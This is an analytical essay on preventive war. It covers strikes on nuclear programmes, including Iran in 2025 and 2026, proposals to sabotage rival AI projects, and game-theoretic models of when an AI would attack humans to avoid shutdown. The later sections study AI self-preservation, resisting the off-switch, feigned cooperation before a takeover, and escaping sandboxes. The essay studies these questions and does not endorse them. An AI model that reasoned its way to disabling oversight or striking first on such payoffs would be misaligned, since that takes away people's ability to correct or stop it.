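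Fuhrmann, by contrast, thinks there is evidence that past strikes delayed the programmes they hit. Both claims can be true. Suppose a state left alone has a 10% chance of having a bomb in five years and a 30% chance in fifteen. A strike might cut the five-year chance to zero but raise the fifteen-year chance to 60% by making the state more determined. A government that expects a war within five years could then reasonably strike, but one more concerned with the long term should not. Strikes don't always lead a state to try again, however. Syria bulldozed what was left of al Kibar and is not known to have built another reactor.

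Braut-Hegghammer argues that Israel's attack, which was meant to prevent an Iraqi weapons programme, started one. The spiral model predicts something similar, though in her account Iraq began to arm only after it was bombed. Her conclusion depends on what Saddam would have done without the attack, which historians cannot establish from archives. He went to war with two neighbours within ten years, so he might have wanted a bomb anyway.

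### Iran in 2025 and 2026

Fuhrmann advised great caution about attacking Iran, which at the time looked like a much harder target than Iraq had been. Iran had several important nuclear sites instead of one, and it could respond to an attack by closing the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil passes.

By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. A bomb needs about 90%. The 2015 nuclear deal, which the United States left in 2018, had allowed only 3.67%. But the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026) reports that US intelligence still thought in 2025 that Iran had stopped its weapons programme in 2003 and had not authorised a new one.

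On 13 June 2025, during nuclear talks between Iran and the United States, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, missile factories, commanders and nuclear scientists. A House of Commons Library briefing republished by Tax Research UK records that Israel called the attack "pre-emptive", on the grounds that Iran was closer than ever to a nuclear weapon. That is a reason for a preventive attack, since the danger was a weapon Iran might later acquire. Israel also had an unusually good opportunity. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict With Iran* describes how Israeli strikes had hit Iran's air defences in 2024, and how Iran's allies in Lebanon and Syria had suffered heavy losses or fallen from power.

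On 21 June the United States joined in and bombed the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Iran fired at an American air base in Qatar two days later, and President Trump announced a ceasefire the same day.

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be working at the time. Accounts of how far they set Iran back differ, even within the US government. Its 2025 National Security Strategy called the programme "significantly degraded", while its 2026 National Defense Strategy called it "obliterated". The IAEA estimated a delay of months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

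The strikes also deprived the outside world of most of its knowledge of the programme. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

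On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, on a far larger scale. The talks had failed, and Iran would not agree to end all enrichment (House of Commons Library, *Iran in 2026*, 2026). Trump's stated aims included stopping Iran from ever getting a nuclear weapon, destroying its missiles and navy, and ending its support for armed groups abroad. The strikes killed the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states, and effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz. Two days into the war, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said the agency had no evidence of a structured Iranian programme to make nuclear weapons.

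The two sides agreed to a ceasefire in April and an interim deal in June, but they have kept trading strikes. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reported an American attack on an Iranian missile site and Iranian drones over the Gulf as late as mid-November. It is unclear what this second war did to Iran's nuclear sites. In early March, the IAEA saw damage to the entrances at Natanz but none to facilities holding nuclear material. It later saw damage to some non-nuclear buildings nearby.

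In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) describes the board's next meeting, in November, where the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Inspectors had not entered any of the bombed sites for almost a year and a half, and nobody outside Iran could account for the highly enriched uranium.

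Iran answered that inspections could not resume while the United States was threatening to attack its nuclear sites, according to JNS's *IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*|JNS. This may be an excuse, since a government hiding uranium would give the same answer. But a government would also say this if it no longer believed any assurance that restraint would keep it safe. Israel bombed Iran during one set of negotiations, and the United States and Israel bombed it soon after another. Iran's leaders may struggle to see what they would gain from an inspection. But every month without inspections makes a secret programme look more likely to the United States and Israel, and so makes a third attack more tempting.

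Iran's ability to retaliate did not protect it either. It could close the Strait of Hormuz, and in 2026 it did, but the attackers went ahead anyway. This fits Fuhrmann and Kreps's finding better than it fits their critics' arguments, as do the two countries' long hostility and Iran's autocratic government.

Some scholars had hoped that a state could get much of the benefit of a nuclear bomb by stopping just short of building one. *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence* sets out three ways this could work: an attacker may fear that the state will respond by building the bomb, that it will use one in revenge later, or that it already has one. The chapter also says that the strategy faces many obstacles, and statistical studies disagree about whether it works. It did not protect Iran from attack in 2025. It is still unclear whether Iran will respond by building the bomb. Euronews' *Iran MPs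 debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported a debate on leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which Iran has promised not to build the bomb. According to TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*, a senior lawmaker said later in November that parliament would quickly pass the law needed to withdraw if the state decided to leave.

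### Why North Korea got through

North Korea built a nuclear bomb even though its enemies had strong reasons to stop it, and no one has bombed its nuclear sites. South Korea seriously considered a raid on the Yongbyon complex as early as 1991. After the IAEA found irregularities at North Korea's nuclear plants in the early 1990s, the country announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. William Perry, the US defence secretary during the 1994 crisis, later wrote that the Americans had been "prepared to risk a war" to stop the programme. A deal called the Agreed Framework ended the crisis for a time, but North Korea tested nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009. The Federation of American Scientists' *Planning for the Unthinkable* (2025) describes North Korea's targeting plans along with those of other nuclear-armed states.

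North Korea's history is weaker evidence than it seems that Iran's mistake was to stop short of a bomb, or that any frightened government should finish one as fast as it can. North Korea's enemies did not attack it in 1994, twelve years before its first nuclear test, so nuclear weapons cannot have protected it then. It already had a huge army and artillery within range of Seoul, and American officials thought a war would be too destructive. Iran's missiles and allied militias served a similar purpose until 2024, when Israel seriously damaged them.

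Finishing the bomb doesn't completely remove the danger of attack, either. The Soviet Union seriously considered striking Chinese nuclear facilities in 1969, five years after China's first test, but did not attack. The most serious attack on a nuclear-armed state's nuclear sites in Fuhrmann's survey came in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona and missed.

A government that compares Iran with North Korea could therefore conclude that it needs a bomb, or a way to make attacking it too damaging until it has one. Either conclusion favours arming and would worry its neighbours.

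### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Some strategists expect states to attack advanced AI projects before they mature, as Israel attacked Iraq's Osirak reactor. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, argues that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. The paper focuses on superintelligence, which it defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

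*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state racing to build superintelligence gives its rivals a reason to sabotage the project, whether or not it can control the system. If it loses control, all states are in danger. If it keeps control, it could use the system to invent weapons that leave its rivals defenceless, perhaps by finding their nuclear submarines or shooting down their missiles. The rivals could start by covertly disrupting the computing runs used to train an AI model, and could go as far as physically attacking data centres.

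Hendrycks and colleagues argue that because each state can foresee this, none will dare to bid openly for dominance. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They claim that it already describes the AI superpowers' position, because AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage.

Mutual assured destruction relies on forces that would survive an attack. Under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), each state threatens to strike the other's AI project before the other has attacked anyone, and the threat works only if the project would not survive. MAIM therefore depends on states leaving their most valuable projects exposed, although each state would be safer if its own were protected. In this respect, MAIM is closer to a standing threat of preventive attack than to a second-strike capability.

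Whether the threat of sabotage deters a state from bidding for superintelligence depends on how much the state hopes to gain. Suppose that holding back is worth 3 to the state, a successful bid is worth 10, and a sabotaged bid is worth −2. If sabotage works with probability s, a bid is worth 10(1 − s) − 2s = 10 − 12s on average, which is less than 3 only if s is above about 58%. If success were worth 100, s would have to be above about 95%. So sabotage has to be more reliable when states expect superintelligence to be more decisive, because that expectation makes a state more willing to risk sabotage, even as it makes rivals more willing to attack.

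### Objections to MAIM

Several policy researchers have criticised the idea, citing unclear red lines, dispersed computing, nuclear escalation and the pressure to strike early. They include Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash; Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr; David Abecassis; and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney.

Deterrence needs a line that both sides can recognise. A nuclear test is hard to miss, and inspectors can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium. AI systems improve gradually, and a data centre that trains a dangerous model may look the same from outside as one that runs an office assistant. The Osirak reactor posed the same problem on a smaller scale. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tell each other in advance which actions would bring which responses, and to make their data centres more transparent. But they list defining these thresholds and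 monitoring rival projects among their "wicked problems", which have no purely technical solution.

The computing may also be spread out. Suppose a state could finish its project at any one of five separate sites, and a rival has an independent 90% chance of disabling each. The chance of disabling all five is 59%, just enough to deter a bid in the first example above. A sixth site would cut it to 53%, which is not enough. Real projects might slow down a lot if they lost most of their sites, so this overstates the bidder's advantage. But a state that expects sabotage has a strong reason to build more sites, harden them and hide them.

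Fear of escalation could stop a state from carrying out the threat. The states that lost reactors to Israeli raids had no nuclear weapons, but the most likely targets of MAIM, the United States and China, both have them. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that sabotage can start small and in secret, and that states can put data centres far from cities so that an attack kills fewer people. Covert sabotage discourages a state that blames its own methods when a training run fails, but a state that suspects sabotage may discount the failures and keep trying, in which case the saboteur has to escalate or give up.

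If the saboteur has to act before the danger is certain, it will also be tempted to act early. AI that helps to build better AI could improve so quickly that a rival has no time to respond. To be safe, the rival would have to attack projects at an earlier stage, when more of them would be harmless. And if a project is going to be spread over six sites next year, the rival has a reason to attack it now. Even a planned deterrent could then produce the rush to strike first that it was supposed to prevent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack even if the fear were unjustified.

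Views differ widely on how likely preventive conflict over AI is, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) places Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end and Burdette and his colleagues at the low end. If Burdette and his colleagues are right, the world is safer from a war over AI than Hendrycks and his co-authors think, but the deterrent they describe, MAIM, is also weaker, because states have little reason to fear an unlikely attack.

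The case for MAIM therefore depends largely on whether there is a better alternative. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja have since argued that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. On that view, promises are worthless and states can rely only on the power to sabotage. Patell and Guest object that this ignores the possibility of deliberately building trust.

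### Showing that a lead is not a threat

Patell and Guest ask what the United States could do if it were about to pull far ahead in AI. They doubt that AI will let any country permanently impose its will on all the others, but they point out that a rival might attack because it believed this would happen. A rival would most fear what they call "trampling", in which the United States uses its lead to threaten the rival's survival. Restraint, as they use the word, is a decision not to do this even if AI made it easy. They think restraint would benefit the United States, which would lose a great deal in a war with a major power even if it won.

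The reassurance would have to cover the government even if private companies built the AI. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the win as a sign of American state power.

A promise of restraint faces two difficulties that ordinary diplomatic promises do not. Patell and Guest call the first the power shift problem. A state that behaves well while others can punish it may behave differently once they can't, and a penalty that looks large now may look trivial next to what the state could gain. This is the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell describe, with a very large shift in power. They call the second the type shift problem. Even if the present government is sincere, its successors may not be, and gaining so much power might change the present government too.

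A promise is more believable if whoever makes it would lose something by breaking it. A US president could declare publicly that the country would use powerful AI only in ways that respect other countries' sovereignty, and would then lose face by going back on it. This would reassure other countries only if the loss exceeded what even an aggressive America would expect to gain. Otherwise an aggressive government would make the same promise and break it later. Patell and Guest doubt that embarrassment is enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if doing so seemed to benefit the country, and other countries can punish a broken promise only if they still have some power afterwards.

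They therefore also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, measures that would make trampling very difficult or impossible. Their proposals range from the familiar to the speculative:

- diplomacy
- writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that specify how an AI model should behave
- hardware that prevents AI systems from having certain capabilities
- rules on who may use the most powerful systems and how, and limits on the power to go to war
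- further off, escrow arrangements and systems that degrade automatically

The last group depends partly on technology that does not exist.

Patell and Guest concede that all this would probably fail if a rival were sure that the United States was about to become dominant and wanted to trample it. They are more hopeful about a rival with doubts. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that AI can give one country such dominance, a 50% chance that the United States will get it if so, and a 40% chance that it would then trample others. The rival's overall risk of being trampled is 6%. If it would go to war over any risk above 5%, measures that halved the 40% figure would lower the overall risk to 3%, and the rival would not go to war. If the rival were certain that AI could give one country dominance and that the United States would get it, the risk would be 40%, and the same measures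 would only lower it to 20%, still above the 5% threshold.

A rival that expects to catch up in ten years might need reassurance only until then.

Much depends on reputation, because a state known for restraint is easier to believe. The recent American record makes American assurances harder to believe. The Chinese government could look at how the United States treated Iran, a weaker rival with an unfinished programme, which it bombed in 2025, while negotiations were under way, and again in 2026. American officials can reply that Iran is a special case because of decades of hostility and its years of evading inspectors. China also has nuclear weapons and Iran does not, so Iran may be a poor guide to what Washington would do to China today. But the Chinese government would be concerned with a future in which AI had made those weapons useless, and its position might then be more like Iran's.

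## The case that the power to shut down an AI gives it a reason to strike first

Governments that fear a rival's AI project might attack it before it is finished. The AI itself could also have a reason to attack, if it can plan ahead and expects people to switch it off. It can't achieve its goal once it is switched off, so almost any goal gives it a reason to prevent that, even if it doesn't hate anyone or value its own life. The off-switch may then have the same defect as bombers parked on open airfields. It threatens the AI, but it protects people only if the AI can't disable it first.

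In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) present this worry as a game between humans and AGI, which they believe is the first formal model of its kind. They conclude that under today's laws each side would probably do best by attacking the other, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

### Which AI systems the model covers

The argument applies only to an AI whose goals conflict with people's, that can reason strategically, and that has at least moderate power.

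Goals can conflict because developers shape an AI's goals indirectly, by rewarding behaviour they like, and the AI may learn a goal that merely coincided with the reward during training. In one experiment, researchers wanted an AI to collect apples in a simulated world full of monsters, where it also needed shields. When they moved it to a world without monsters, it kept collecting shields. An AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend is called misaligned, and the mismatch doesn't have to be large to cause trouble. If a company's AI shares 40% of the company's goals and another available AI shares 80%, the company has a good commercial reason to replace the first with the second.

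Strategic reasoning means predicting what others will do and planning around it. An AI with this ability could foresee being shut down and copy itself to other computers first, whereas one without it might keep pursuing the wrong goal until someone switched it off.

Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems into three levels of power:

- **Low:** people can reliably control the AI, however much its goals conflict with theirs.
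- **Moderate:** the AI has some chance of escaping or defeating human control, but it also runs a real risk of losing.
- **High:** the AI could reliably overpower humanity.

They place today's systems at the low level, giving as an example GPT-4, a 2023 model that its owner could turn off instantly. Rendall and colleagues cite evidence that more recent systems have knowingly broken rules meant to constrain them, but doing that is still much less than surviving a determined effort to shut them down.

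Fear of shutdown matters most when an AI is moderately capable, because a weaker AI can't act on it and a much stronger one has little to fear. Salib and Goldstein expect this middle range to be wide and to last for some time. If AI passed through it in a few weeks, their model would apply only briefly, though that period could be decisive.

### What each side gains by attacking

The model treats humans as one player and AIs as another. This is a large simplification for humans but may be a smaller one for AIs, since a million copies that share a goal and can coordinate would behave much like a single decision-maker.

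Each side can attack or hold back. A human attack can mean shutdown, retraining or confinement, and an AI attack is anything that might stop humans from pursuing their goals. If either side attacks, it has reason to leave the other unable to retaliate. If an AI killed one chief executive to avoid being shut down, a much larger group of people would then attack it, and if people disabled an AI only briefly, it could retaliate later.

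| | Humans attack | Humans hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI holds back** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The numbers are illustrative, and the result depends on their order. Peace is worth 6,000 in total, or 3,000 to each side. A one-sided attack destroys 1,000 and leaves the rest to the attacker, while a war that both sides start destroys 4,000 and leaves each with 1,000. In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 against a peaceful rival, and 1,000 instead of nothing against an attacker.

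Salib and Goldstein argue that people would gain by attacking even a peaceful AI, because the law treats an AI as the property of the company that made it. The company may delete the AI at will, and any computing time the AI spends on its own goals earns the company nothing. If the AI resisted, the police and eventually the government would take the company's side. The AI has a similar motive to attack people, because the chips and electricity they use for their own purposes are wasted from its point of view.

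The company also has too little reason to be careful. It gets the benefit of replacing the AI, but the AI might retaliate against anyone it expects to help enforce the shutdown, which could mean all of humanity. The company might therefore take a risk that humanity as a whole would refuse.

### Why more punishment would not help

Human societies usually deal with violence by threatening to punish it. Salib and Goldstein argue that this would not deter an AI that already expects to be shut down. Such an AI would be like a murderer who already faces execution and so risks no further penalty by killing a witness. In the model, an AI that expects an attack gets 0 if it submits and 1,000 on average if it fights. The 1,000 could represent a one-in-five chance of winning 5,000. Even a one-in-a-hundred chance of winning 5,000 would be worth 50, which is still more than the AI gets by submitting.

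This reasoning holds only if shutdown is the worst thing people can do to the AI, which it may not be. People could undo what an AI had already achieved, and an AI that cared about those results might submit to protect them. The model also assigns the AI a payoff of 0 for every kind of human attack, from confinement to deletion, but an AI confined to a few computers might still achieve something. If that was worth more than 1,000 to it, it would give in instead of fighting, much as a government in Powell's games can end a crisis by backing down.

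More importantly, the argument requires the AI to expect shutdown even if it doesn't attack. A threat to shut it down only if it attacks could deter it. But the AI that Salib and Goldstein describe has no assurance that it will be safe if it holds back. They propose legal rights for AI systems as a way to provide that assurance.

### Whether fear would cause the attack

With these payoffs, the AI would attack even if it were certain that people meant it no harm, because 5,000 is more than 3,000. It would also attack if the off-switch didn't exist. In this model, therefore, the two sides would fight over resources, and the threat of shutdown only adds to a motive the AI already has.

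The threat of shutdown becomes decisive if a one-sided attack is worth less than peace. Suppose a surprise attack by either side works only half the time and leaves the attacker with nothing if it fails, so that a one-sided attack is worth 2,500 on average. If the other payoffs stay the same, this is an assurance game. Let p be the chance, in the AI's view, that people will attack.

- Holding back is worth 3,000(1 − p).
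- Attacking is worth 2,500(1 − p) + 1,000p.

Attacking is the better choice for an AI when p, the chance it assigns to a human attack, is above 1/3. It would keep the peace if it put that chance at one in four, but not if it put it at one in two. The same threshold applies to humans estimating the chance that the AI will attack.

The threshold falls as a surprise attack becomes more reliable. If it works 40% of the time, the AI attacks only when p is above 1/2. At 55%, the threshold is 1/5. Once it works more than 60% of the time, the AI attacks no matter how peaceful people seem, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again. As an AI becomes more capable, it could therefore go from needing a strong suspicion to justify an attack to needing none.

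Salib and Goldstein accept that an assurance game or the game of chicken might fit instead of the prisoner's dilemma. In chicken, the worst outcome for both sides is a war that both start, so a side that is sure of being attacked does best to submit, and fear of attack discourages it from attacking. Chicken would fit an AI only if losing a war were worse for it than being shut down. Salib and Goldstein chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest of these games to escape. That is a sensible way to test a remedy, but it gives no evidence that humans and AIs will face a prisoner's dilemma.

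Rendall and colleagues describe something closer to the assurance game. They doubt that people could control a superintelligence determined to thwart them, since it could copy itself across the internet or talk someone into leaving it plugged in. People would therefore have a reason to act early, while they could still stop the AI from becoming superintelligent. An AI that anticipated this would have a reason to act earlier still, even if both sides preferred to cooperate. Rendall and colleagues raise this as a possibility but do not model it, and they leave open whether an AI would prefer to cooperate.

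Peace lasts only if both sides prefer it. If only people do, the AI attacks for gain, and people attack too if they foresee this. Likewise, an AI that prefers peace still has to fight or submit if its owner gains by replacing it.

### What a small risk of shutdown does

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an AI whose only reason to take over is to avoid being shut down. The AI earns a reward of 1 for each step it carries on with its work, and at each step there is a chance p that people will shut it down permanently. It can take over once, at a cost C, after which nobody can shut it down. Taking over does not increase its reward per step.

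The AI values each step's reward at a fraction γ of the one before, which economists call a discount factor. Its two options are then worth:

- staying under human control: 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))
- taking over: γ/(1 − γ) − C

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown at each step, staying under human control is worth about 50.3 and taking over is worth 99 − C. The AI therefore gains 48.7 − C by taking over, so it would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to escape a 1% chance of shutdown at each step. The gain is this large because the risk accumulates, and an AI that stays under human control has only a 37% chance of still running after 100 steps.

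If there is no chance of shutdown, staying is worth 100. Taking over is worth at most 99, because the AI loses one step's reward while taking over, so it has no reason to attack.

An impatient AI has less reason to strike first. If a takeover has no downside for the AI, it attacks only if its discount factor is above 1/(1 + √p), where p is the chance of being shut down at each step. For a 1% chance, that threshold is about 0.91. An AI that valued each step half as much as the one before would not attack even if p were 50%. But such an AI would also be bad at long projects, which are much of what companies want AGI for.

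Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which makes attacking look much better than it would to an AI of moderate power. If a takeover instead succeeds with probability q, and failure leaves the AI with nothing, it is worth 99q − C. At a 1% risk of shutdown, q must then be above about 51% for attacking to be the better choice, even if C is zero. The table shows the minimum q at other levels of risk.

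| Chance of shutdown at each step | Value of staying under control | Chance of success needed if a takeover is free | Chance of success needed if it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | Never attacks | Never attacks |
| 0.1% | 91.0 | 92% | Never attacks |
| 1% | 50.3 | 51% | 61% |
| 10% | 9.2 | 9% | 19% |
| 100% | 1 | 1% | 11% |

The power to shut an AI down can therefore make people safer or less safe, depending on how they use it. If they can defeat most takeovers, q is low and the AI has a reason to cooperate. If they often shut down AIs that are cooperating, they raise p, and an AI may attempt a takeover even when it is unlikely to succeed. On these numbers, people are safest if they can stop almost any takeover and hardly ever shut down an AI that cooperates. This policy would be costly for a company that wants to replace its AI every few months.

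### When the AI expects to get stronger

An AI that always succeeds has no reason to delay, so in Saklakov's model it attacks at once or never. He notes that the analysis would be more complex if waiting improved its chances. Suppose that a takeover costs nothing, and that its chance of success is 40% now and will jump to 90% after 20 steps. With a 1% risk of shutdown at each step, the AI's options are worth:

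- attacking now: 39.6
- never attacking: 50.3
- waiting 20 steps and then attacking: about 76

The AI does best by cooperating for 20 steps and then attacking. People could learn very little about its plans from its good behaviour before the attack.

If people become suspicious and raise the chance of shutdown to 10% at each step, waiting is worth only about 17 and never attacking about 9, so the AI attacks immediately. The precautions provoke the attack that people feared, as B's bombers did in the first worked example.

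But the precautions have also made people safer. When they trusted the AI, it had an 82% chance of lasting 20 steps and then a 90% chance of winning, so it would have taken over about 74% of the time. If the precautions provoke it into attacking early, it succeeds only 40% of the time. If the AI would never have attacked, though, suspicion may start an unnecessary fight. People who can't tell which kind of AI they face have to decide whether it would be worse to trust one that would attack or to provoke one that wouldn't.

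### Whether trust could be stable

Saklakov also lets people choose whether to trust the AI or shut it down first. Unlike Salib and Goldstein, he assumes that people do best when the AI keeps working for them. He argues that if the AI loses nothing by taking over, peace can't last, because people will foresee the takeover and shut the AI down first. Peace is possible if the AI would be worse off fighting. He concludes that the only reliable way to avoid conflict is to ensure this, through the AI's goals or very strong controls.

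This conclusion is stronger than his formula supports. He keeps p, the chance of shutdown, fixed even when people trust the AI. If trusting it means leaving it switched on, p should be close to zero, and under the formula the AI then has nothing to gain by fighting. Peace could be stable even with a misaligned AI, as long as it believed it was safe. But it would have to be very sure. If the AI lost nothing by attempting a takeover and was certain to succeed, it would attack once it put the risk of shutdown above about one in 10,000 per step. This peace also depends on the AI wanting only safety, and would break down if the AI could gain resources by attacking, as Salib and Goldstein assume.

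People would find it hard to check whether an AI had anything to gain by fighting. Saklakov cites proofs that computing the best plan for a complex decision can be intractable in the worst case. Developers may therefore be unable to calculate in advance whether an AI would do better by attacking. Tests of particular systems may still be useful, but developers can't assume that more computing power will settle the question.

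### Why the two sides might not reach a deal

Even if each side has a reason to attack, both might do better with a deal. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein starts from the fact that most conflicts never become wars, and uses Fearon's bargaining model to ask what might stop humans and AIs from reaching a deal.

One objection is that AIs have no government and so could not fight a war. Goldstein replies that they might build up to war, starting with strikes at the companies that use them, then pooling money and protecting each other. He adds that they would not need a government, since most modern wars are civil wars. AIs and people might be like two ethnic groups in one country, and loosely organised AIs could still fight as guerrillas. He thinks states with weak institutions would be most at risk.

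The first obstacle to a deal is disagreement about who would win. In a war over Fearon's $100 prize that costs each side $20, people who think they have an 80% chance of winning expect to gain $60. If the AI thinks its own chance is 70%, it expects to gain $50. Together they expect $110, so no division of the $100 satisfies both. With these costs, a deal is possible only if the two estimates add up to 140% or less.

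Governments can count each other's tanks and study past wars, but AI capabilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought a war against AI, and the two sides might interpret the same evidence very differently. Goldstein therefore thinks large disagreements are likely. But uncertainty could also make both sides cautious, as it did the players in Abbink, Dong and Huang's rocket game.

Rapid shifts in power are the second obstacle. AI systems improve as developers add data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and they might eventually improve themselves. People would then face the same commitment problem as a declining state. Suppose they have a 90% chance of winning now, with the same payoffs as the declining state in the earlier example. They would do better to attack if they expected that chance to drop below about 88% within a year. Economic growth rarely shifts power that fast,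 as Monteiro and Debs found, but progress in AI might. Because people own the computers the AI runs on, they can slow its growth, an option a declining state usually lacks against its rival.

The third obstacle is that the two sides may have no obvious way to limit a fight once it starts. Enemies often observe limits that each expects the other to recognise, such as a border or a ban on bombing cities. Schelling called these limits focal points. Goldstein points out that focal points tend to rest on similarities between the two sides. AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory, in which case a promise to spare each other's cities would protect only people. If small clashes can't be contained, Salib and Goldstein have better grounds for treating every attack as an attempt at total victory. Data centres and power stations might provide some of the missing similarity, because both people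 and AIs would need them.

The off-switch is itself hard to bargain over, because handing it over changes each side's chance of winning a war. Suppose the AI has an even chance of winning a war over the same $100. War is worth $30 to it, so it should accept a peaceful share of $45. People agree to this share if the AI lets them install a reliable off-switch. Once they have the switch, the AI's chance of winning falls to 10%, and war would cost it $10 on average. People could then take back all $45, and the AI would do better to accept this than to fight. An AI that foresaw this would refuse the switch. If people already had the switch, they would have the same reason not to give it up.

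The AI might avoid this by conceding control in small pieces, as states can with land. It could let people control one data centre at a time and see whether they kept their word. But if a copy in any one data centre could restore all the others, people would have little power to shut the AI down until they controlled the last one.

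## The case that an AI's goals matter more than its fear

In the models of the previous section, an AI resembles a rival state whose goals are fixed, so people can only threaten it, reassure it or bargain with it. Governments are in this position with each other. The United States could bomb Iran's enrichment plants, but it could not make Iran's leaders want something else. A company that builds an AI, however, has some say in what the AI wants. If the company could build an AI that didn't mind being shut down, it could keep the off-switch without giving the AI a reason to strike first, and neither side would need threats or promises. This is the best reason to doubt that lessons from deterrence between states apply to AI.

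### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how such an AI might reason. In the game, a robot wants whatever is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. It has a plan and three choices. It can carry out the plan at once, disabling the off-switch if necessary, tell the human about the plan and wait, which gives her a chance to switch it off, or switch itself off.

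Suppose an AI wants to reorganise a company's records. It thinks there is a 70% chance that this will benefit the owner by 10 and a 30% chance that it will harm her by 15. If the AI is off, nothing happens, which is worth 0.

- Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 15 = 2.5.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, if the owner knows whether the plan is good, because she will stop it whenever it would do harm.

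The AI gains 4.5 by waiting, which equals the expected harm the owner prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never gains by bypassing a human who always chooses correctly. If the robot thinks its plan could turn out well or badly, bypassing her leaves it worse off.

In the bomber example, A had more reason to strike as an attack by B became more likely. A high chance of shutdown gives this AI no such reason, because the owner presses the switch only when the AI would have wanted her to. Nate Soares and others had less success in an earlier attempt with an AI whose goals were fixed. At best, they could make it indifferent between disabling its off-switch and switching itself off.

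### When the AI is confident or the human errs

The AI has less to gain from waiting as it becomes more certain of its plan. If the owner sometimes makes the wrong choice, the AI may do better to bypass her. The table uses the same payoffs and assumes that she errs equally often whether the plan is good or bad.

| AI's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the owner never errs | Error rate above which the AI bypasses her |
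|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.5 | 7 | 39% |
| 90% | 7.5 | 9 | 14% |
| 99% | 9.75 | 9.9 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

An AI that is 99% sure it is right would therefore disable the switch if the owner chose wrongly one time in fifty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead assume that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. Human mistakes then do less harm, but a confident enough AI still bypasses an unreliable enough human. Sometimes it should, as in their example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give the toddler an off-switch.

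Developers could try to make the AI very unsure of what people want, but this would make it less useful because it would struggle to tell which plans were worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows when the AI has more options, as a more capable system would.

They also assume that the AI can learn whether its plan is good only from the human's decision. If it had another way to find out, it might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself. In the example, an AI that could learn the answer without losing anything would get 7 by doing this. It would get the same by waiting for an owner who never made mistakes, and less by waiting for one who sometimes did.

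The most important assumption is that the AI wants what is good for people. The AI that learned to collect shields for their own sake in the earlier experiment would learn nothing about the value of shields from a person's decision to switch it off. It would treat shutdown only as something to avoid if possible. The game shows that the right kind of goal removes the fear of shutdown, but it doesn't show how to give an AI that goal.

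### An AI that wants to be shut down

The off-switch game also relies on people to press the switch when they should. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, points out that they may misjudge how dangerous an AI is, or keep it running because it is so useful. He explores making shutdown the AI's main goal, a stranger idea that others, including Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson, had already discussed. The AI would help people only if it couldn't get itself shut down.

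In Conitzer's design, the AI works inside a deliberately weak sandbox, or closed computing environment, inside a second one made as strong as possible. A button between the two switches the AI off. Any ability that would worry the developers should also be enough to reach the button. For example, they could set up a public website and shut the AI down as soon as anyone visited it. If the AI gained free access to the internet, or learned to talk people into doing things for it, it could arrange a visit and get the shutdown it wanted. A weaker AI would have to keep doing its job.

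If an AI wanted to be shut down, the worst outcome for it in Salib and Goldstein's game would become the best one, so it would have no reason to strike first to prevent it. But the threat of shutdown could no longer deter the AI either, and if it couldn't reach the shutdown button, it might misbehave in the hope that people would press it.

Conitzer names many other dangers:

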